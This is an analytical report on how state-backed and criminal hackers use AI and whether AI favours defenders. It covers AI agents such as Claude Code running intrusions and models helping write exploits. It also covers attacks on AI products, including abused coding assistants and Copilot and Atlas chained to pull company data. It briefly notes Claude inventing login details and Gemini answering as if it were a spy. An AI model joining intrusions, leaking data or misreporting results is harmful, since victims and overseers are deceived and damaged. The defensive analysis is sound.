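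In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the best-known case outside Microsoft. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Outside researchers complained that it had published no technical traces for other defenders to check. Anthropic itself said Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work.

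In June 2026, three Anthropic researchers gave more detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The group had connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools, and the agent explored networks, collected credentials and moved between systems, deciding for itself what to try next. People set the goals and directed the final download of stolen data. The attack involved 30 recognised techniques. Dozens of much less dangerous attackers used about as many, but this attack stood out because the agent linked the techniques together. The extra detail makes the account more believable, but it comes from the same company and outsiders still can't check it.

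Guru and her colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each from 0 to 100 on how threatening the user was, how much the model could help and how much harm might follow. The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They gave no separate figures for state-backed groups, so the result is about attackers in general.

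Their figures partly support both sides. Of the 832 users, 69% wanted help developing tools, mostly malware, and only 54 used Claude to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. This is close to what Hassold said in January, that hackers use AI mostly outside the attack itself. But technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This fits Schloemer's prediction that weaker groups will catch up, though much of the score reflects potential harm rather than successful attacks.

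Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June that a suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against Asian technology companies (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). She said that one agent mapped its target and switched between tools by its own reasoning. She described such groups as experimenting.

Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) best puts AI's role in proportion. It mainly covers July 2025 to June 2026, and its opening pages describe state-backed operations as having more reach than ever, including into critical infrastructure, but do not attribute this to AI. A summary that Microsoft (2026) published for security chiefs traces how AI attacks became more autonomous. In autumn 2025 AI helped to orchestrate the campaign that Anthropic reported, the only state-backed one in this sequence. By the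 following spring two models could complete a 32-step attack without human help on a simulated company that nobody was defending. Autonomous attacks on real victims followed in July, beginning with a case of extortion. Microsoft added that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity was still low and that people still meaningfully directed most complex break-ins.

### Whether models can produce new exploits

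In January Hassold dismissed the idea that models would give attackers a stream of exploits for unknown flaws. By June Google had found criminals who used a model to help discover such a flaw and write an exploit for it. They planned to use it on many victims, but Google and the software's maker fixed the flaw first. This case shows that models can help attackers find and exploit unknown flaws, but not that they produce a stream of such exploits.

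It was also the only confirmed case that Google had seen, and the people behind it did not work for a state. Joyce said one could "infer" that states were doing significant research of this kind, and she expected that other exploits developed with AI were already in use. Her inference about states is a guess, though a sensible one, since governments have money and patient staff. The closest case she had observed was a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits. The group ended up with a larger arsenal than it could practically have managed without AI. APT45 overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Onyx Sleet, and only three months earlier Schloemer had told DeGrippo that he didn't know of North Korean groups using AI for vulnerability research.

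Hassold's comparison with funny fantasy football names fails because a computer can check whether an exploit works but can't reliably check whether a name is funny. Software built around a model can have it try thousands of ideas and throw away the failures, so the model needs to be creative only occasionally. Joyce said that attackers had done this with less sophisticated models, given the right software around them.

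### Whether speed is a new capability

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that the methods are familiar. Microsoft found no novel techniques in 2024, and in 2026 its own testers still said that AI creates no new class of attack but "collapses the effort" needed to use existing ones. DeGrippo calls this "accelerated". Schloemer and Vlad thought the acceleration was large enough to change which groups are dangerous.

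Whether they are right depends on how quickly attackers work compared with defenders. Suppose a company takes a week to patch a newly announced flaw. If attackers need three weeks to write an exploit, the company is safe before the first attack. If they need a day, it is exposed for six days every time, even though the exploit is the same. Microsoft now puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw in the wild to a working exploit at under 24 hours. That speed gives attackers access they would not otherwise have had, so it seems fair to call it a capability.

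AI has also given state-backed hackers at least one new way into their victims' systems, though only because the victims use AI too. In November Google described a suspected North Korean group that broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the group used AI to help deceive its targets, then abused the victims' AI coding assistants to spread its malware. Few companies had such assistants in 2023, when the five groups were asking chatbots for help with scripts.

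## Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

In January 2026 DeGrippo asked both guests on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast whether AI was shifting the balance toward attackers or defenders, and who was winning. Messdaghi said that organisations using AI for defence were definitely winning, provided they had prepared for it and knew what was running on their systems. Hassold was "100%" sure that AI helped defenders more, because they had clearer and easier uses for it. DeGrippo did not answer the question herself.

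DeGrippo has come closest to answering this question in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Beyond AI for Security Hype* (2025). She said that security had worked the same way for thousands of years, with better lockpicks leading to better locks, and that this escalation would continue with or without AI. On that view, neither side wins permanently, but one could still be ahead for a year or two, which matters a great deal to anyone who gets broken into during that time.

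### What DeGrippo says AI does for defenders

DeGrippo started in security more than 20 years ago in detection engineering, the job of writing rules that distinguish attacks from ordinary activity. Many of these rules use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns that a lot of people find hard to write. She used to work with teams of "regular expression wizards". Now an analyst can tell an AI in plain English what a rule should catch, then refine the rule with it until the rule is precise. She also thinks AI fills gaps in people's skills, so that someone who reads captured network traffic well but struggles with related tasks can quickly get good at those too.

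Detection rules suit AI because an analyst can test them on old attacks and harmless email to see what they miss and what they wrongly flag. Hassold got much worse results with prose. He had repeatedly asked AI to turn the technical clues from a campaign into a summary he could paste into a report, and he called the summaries terrible because they repeated the clues without explaining why they mattered. He thought AI might need five or ten years to do this well, but his prediction about exploits turned out to be wrong, and this one may be too.

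DeGrippo is hard on defenders who won't learn to use AI. She said in January that "if you fall behind, it will compound so quickly" that you won't believe it, and in March she told listeners to the FBI podcast to "fight fire with fire". Her example was a security worker who has to rank a massive spreadsheet of vulnerabilities by urgency. She got this attitude from John Lambert, her boss when she joined Microsoft, who told her that she was "thinking with the old part of your brain" and should use AI for everything she could. She began giving ChatGPT any task that bored or frustrated her.

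### The electric nail gun

That advice is slightly at odds with her best-known warning. In the January episode, after Messdaghi raised the danger of relying on AI too much, DeGrippo recalled Abraham Maslow's line that a person whose only tool is a hammer tends to see every problem as a nail. She compared AI to an electric nail gun that people pick up and start firing because somebody at work asked whether they had used it, even though the job doesn't need one. People who use a tool with no application for it, she said, "damage and destroy things."

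The two pieces of advice are consistent if the first is about learning to use AI and the second is about deploying it. Planning a child's birthday party with ChatGPT (another of her examples) is a low-risk way to learn where it goes wrong. Mistakes do more harm when a company lets AI block accounts or delete files.

DeGrippo also complained that people trust AI more readily than other software. They reboot their phones and shrug at odd warnings in their cars, yet assume that AI is "definitely right every time". She said she didn't know how this "mind virus" had started. One likely reason is that an LLM's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, while most other software fails visibly.

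Her guest in November, Zack Korman, is chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio. He said that when the company used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect threats, about 0.5% of its answers were horrible. Sometimes the model answered as if it were a spy and began to describe its mission. At that rate, a model judging 100,000 events a day would make 500 bad judgements. Today's models probably do better, but errors still do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A defender whose AI locks everyone out of the payroll system has caused an outage himself, whereas an attacker loses almost nothing if his AI writes a useless email.

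### Operation Winter SHIELD and the basics

DeGrippo is enthusiastic about AI, but she does not think a lack of it is the main reason defenders lose. On 2 February 2026 the FBI began Operation Winter SHIELD, a nine-week campaign to get organisations to adopt ten basic security controls. These include replacing equipment that no longer gets security updates, managing the risk from suppliers and rehearsing the response to an attack. On 5 February, DeGrippo explained in a Microsoft post, *The security implementation gap* (2026), why the company was supporting the campaign.

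Security chiefs can explain why they should install updates and limit access, DeGrippo wrote, but stolen passwords still work and old systems stay connected. She blamed execution, adding, "This is not a knowledge problem." She acknowledged that execution is hard because a control that looks simple on paper has to work across systems that different people designed at different times. On the FBI podcast, she also cited shortages of money and staff. Her post does not mention AI. In it, she argues that attackers' tactics change quickly while the controls that stop them mostly stay the same.

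Leatherman told her that at least one of the ten controls was implicated in 99.9% of the incidents the FBI responds to. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the controls cover so much that investigators could probably find a lapse in almost any organisation, including many that nobody has broken into. A better test would compare organisations that have been broken into with those that haven't.

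Microsoft's own testers give her some support. They say in the company's 2026 Digital Defense Report that most of what they exploit "has nothing to do with AI" (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). The usual failure was "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", meaning accounts keep powerful permissions all the time and nobody checks them properly.

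AI can help with some of this, such as sorting the spreadsheet of vulnerabilities, but it can't supply a budget or persuade a hospital to switch off an old machine that still works.

### What the 97% figure shows

Leatherman also said at the start of the episode that 97% of identity attacks, which try to get in through somebody's account, are password guessing. Attackers either try a few common passwords on many accounts or many passwords on one. The figure is easy to misattribute to DeGrippo, who was the guest. Leatherman gave no source for it, though it probably came from Microsoft.

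The obvious remedy is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, as well as the password. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that it stops over 99% of identity-based attacks. That is a very good reason for an ordinary company worried about ordinary criminals to turn it on.

We can't learn much about the most capable state-backed groups from either figure, because software makes millions of guesses, while a careful spy may need to log in only once. Suppose a company faces 100,000 identity attacks in a year, of which 97,000 are password guesses. If one guess in 10,000 works, guessing causes about ten break-ins. If one in 100 of the other 3,000 attacks works, those attacks cause 30. Guessing would then account for 97% of the attacks but only a quarter of the break-ins. These success rates are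 invented, but the real ones matter just as much, and the 97% figure doesn't include them.

Some state-backed operations don't need to get past a login. Jasper Sleet's IT workers get their accounts from the employers who hire them, and Emerald Sleet often wants only a reply to an email.

Elite groups guess passwords too. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, which works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, had got into Microsoft's own corporate email after guessing the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. The breach is a strong example for DeGrippo's argument about execution, because Microsoft knew what to do but hadn't done it.

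### Her practical advice

DeGrippo's first piece of advice is to make decisions before an attack. When people ask her whether they should pay a ransom, she replies, "You should already know the answer to that." A company's plan should state who decides and how much the company would pay. Microsoft's incident responders have told her that settling this beforehand makes a huge difference. She guessed that about half of organisations have done so.

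DeGrippo wants executives to rehearse as well as technicians, and she explains why with an example from her own life. When she worked at the National Nuclear Security Administration, staff lined up in the car park every quarter to put out a fire in a steel tub. When some bacon caught fire in her kitchen a couple of years later, she knew from those drills how to use an extinguisher.

DeGrippo says a company should work out now how it would remove its AI agents, because an attacker might take over a harmless one and change what it does. She also recommends keeping an "artificial intelligence bill of materials", a list of the models, agents and AI suppliers the company uses. When Google reported in November that suspected North Korean hackers were abusing victims' AI coding assistants, a company with such a list could check it for those assistants instead of asking around.

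Her last piece of advice is to befriend software developers, because "they are terraforming the battlefield". With Microsoft's security response team, she runs a day-long workshop that traces real break-ins back to choices in the code. Some 600 of the company's developers have attended. She found that many had never heard of "indicators", the traces of an attack that she talks about every day. The workshop covers mistakes such as neglected test environments and apps with too many permissions, both of which played a part in the Midnight Blizzard break-in. She called the workshops impactful but gave no figures on whether the developers' code improved. The need is growing, because AI lets developers produce code much faster than anyone used to review it.

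### Microsoft's commercial interest

When Microsoft published its report on the five groups in February 2024, Gary McGraw, a software security veteran, objected that the company was selling defences against a problem it was helping to create. He thought Microsoft should work on making the models themselves more secure.

The conflict of interest shows in DeGrippo's own material. Her Winter SHIELD post recommends Baseline Security Mode, a Microsoft feature. On the FBI podcast, she advised companies to move everything they can to the cloud, where the provider will keep it updated, and warned that whatever remains on their own premises is usually the oldest and hardest to protect. This is sensible advice, but Microsoft sells cloud services. Her move to Palo Alto Networks hasn't removed the conflict, since that company also sells security products.

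In November 2025 DeGrippo said that many security vendors had simply replaced "machine learning" with "artificial intelligence" in their marketing, and that customers should "hold red-hot pokers" to vendors' faces until they prove that their products work. She deserves some credit for saying this while working for a vendor. But it is only a partial reply, because it addresses the charge that the defences are useless and not McGraw's charge that Microsoft helps to make them necessary.

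Microsoft makes the general point in *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* that the capabilities that help attackers also give defenders an opportunity. It could add that safer models from Microsoft and OpenAI would not stop attackers who run their own models, as Emerald Sleet reportedly does.

That answer works well for hackers who use LLMs as tools, but poorly for attacks on the AI products that companies buy. Korman told DeGrippo that he had used Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT's browser, Atlas, together to extract company data, which worked because they guarded against different dangers. He was unimpressed that Atlas seemed to rely on the AI's own judgement for security when a fixed rule could have required a person's approval. Only the makers can fix that. Hassold said in January that attacks on AI systems were probably a more pressing problem than attackers' use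 of AI. If he is right, McGraw's objection has become stronger since he made it.

### Who has the advantage

At the time of McGraw's objection, Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer of AT&T, predicted that LLMs might not look like an immediate threat but would eventually become one of the most powerful offensive weapons of every nation's military. He set no date, so the forecast can't be proved wrong, but the use of agents by Chinese and North Korean groups in 2026 makes it look more plausible.

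Kara Sprague, who runs HackerOne, a company that pays independent hackers to find flaws in its clients' systems, went further. She judged that attackers gained the advantage in 2025 because they adopt AI with fewer constraints. She also has something to sell, but her reason is convincing. Before a bank lets an AI agent act on its network, it has to test the agent, satisfy its lawyers and make sure customers won't be cut off. An attacker can skip those steps and try an agent on somebody else's network the same day.

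Hassold's argument in January was about how many good uses defenders have for AI, while Sprague's is about how soon each side can start using it, so both could be right. By October Microsoft's position was closer to Sprague's. According to Coker, the Digital Defense Report concedes that attackers are getting the advantages of AI first and says that defenders must close the gap.

Between the report's 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of incidents that began with phishing rose from 7% to 23%, and the share that began with an attack on a public-facing application rose from 15% to 24%. AI probably contributed to both increases, since it helps people write messages and find flaws. But these are shares of all incidents, which can rise just because other methods declined, and nobody has measured how much AI contributed.

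The report says that AI has cut some of the work attackers do after a break-in, such as finding passwords and removing data, from days to minutes. Microsoft's *The state of cyber defense* describes defenders as also using AI, to cut response times from hours to minutes. Defenders may still be worse off. If an attacker used to need three days and defenders responded in five hours, they stopped him with most of his work undone, but if both now need 20 minutes, he may well finish. Microsoft's opening statement to the 2026 report says only that AI "can" let defenders work at machine speed, and gives no measurement to compare with the attackers' figure.

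Defenders have one advantage that doesn't depend on reacting quickly. If they find a flaw first and everyone installs the repair, no attacker can use it, however good his AI is. The PHP emergency in October 2026 shows how much this advantage depends on everyone installing the repair. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's maintainers released repairs on 21 October.

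So far defenders had succeeded, using AI to find the flaws before any known attack. But word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to strike before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their own sites. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

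Five days is too short to tell whether attackers or defenders benefited more. The absence of mass attacks is better evidence that criminals didn't use the flaws than that spies didn't, because a state-backed group that used them on a few ministries would have tried hard not to be noticed. AI had found the flaws, but each website's owner still had to install the fix, which is the kind of work that DeGrippo says everyone knows how to do and many don't finish.
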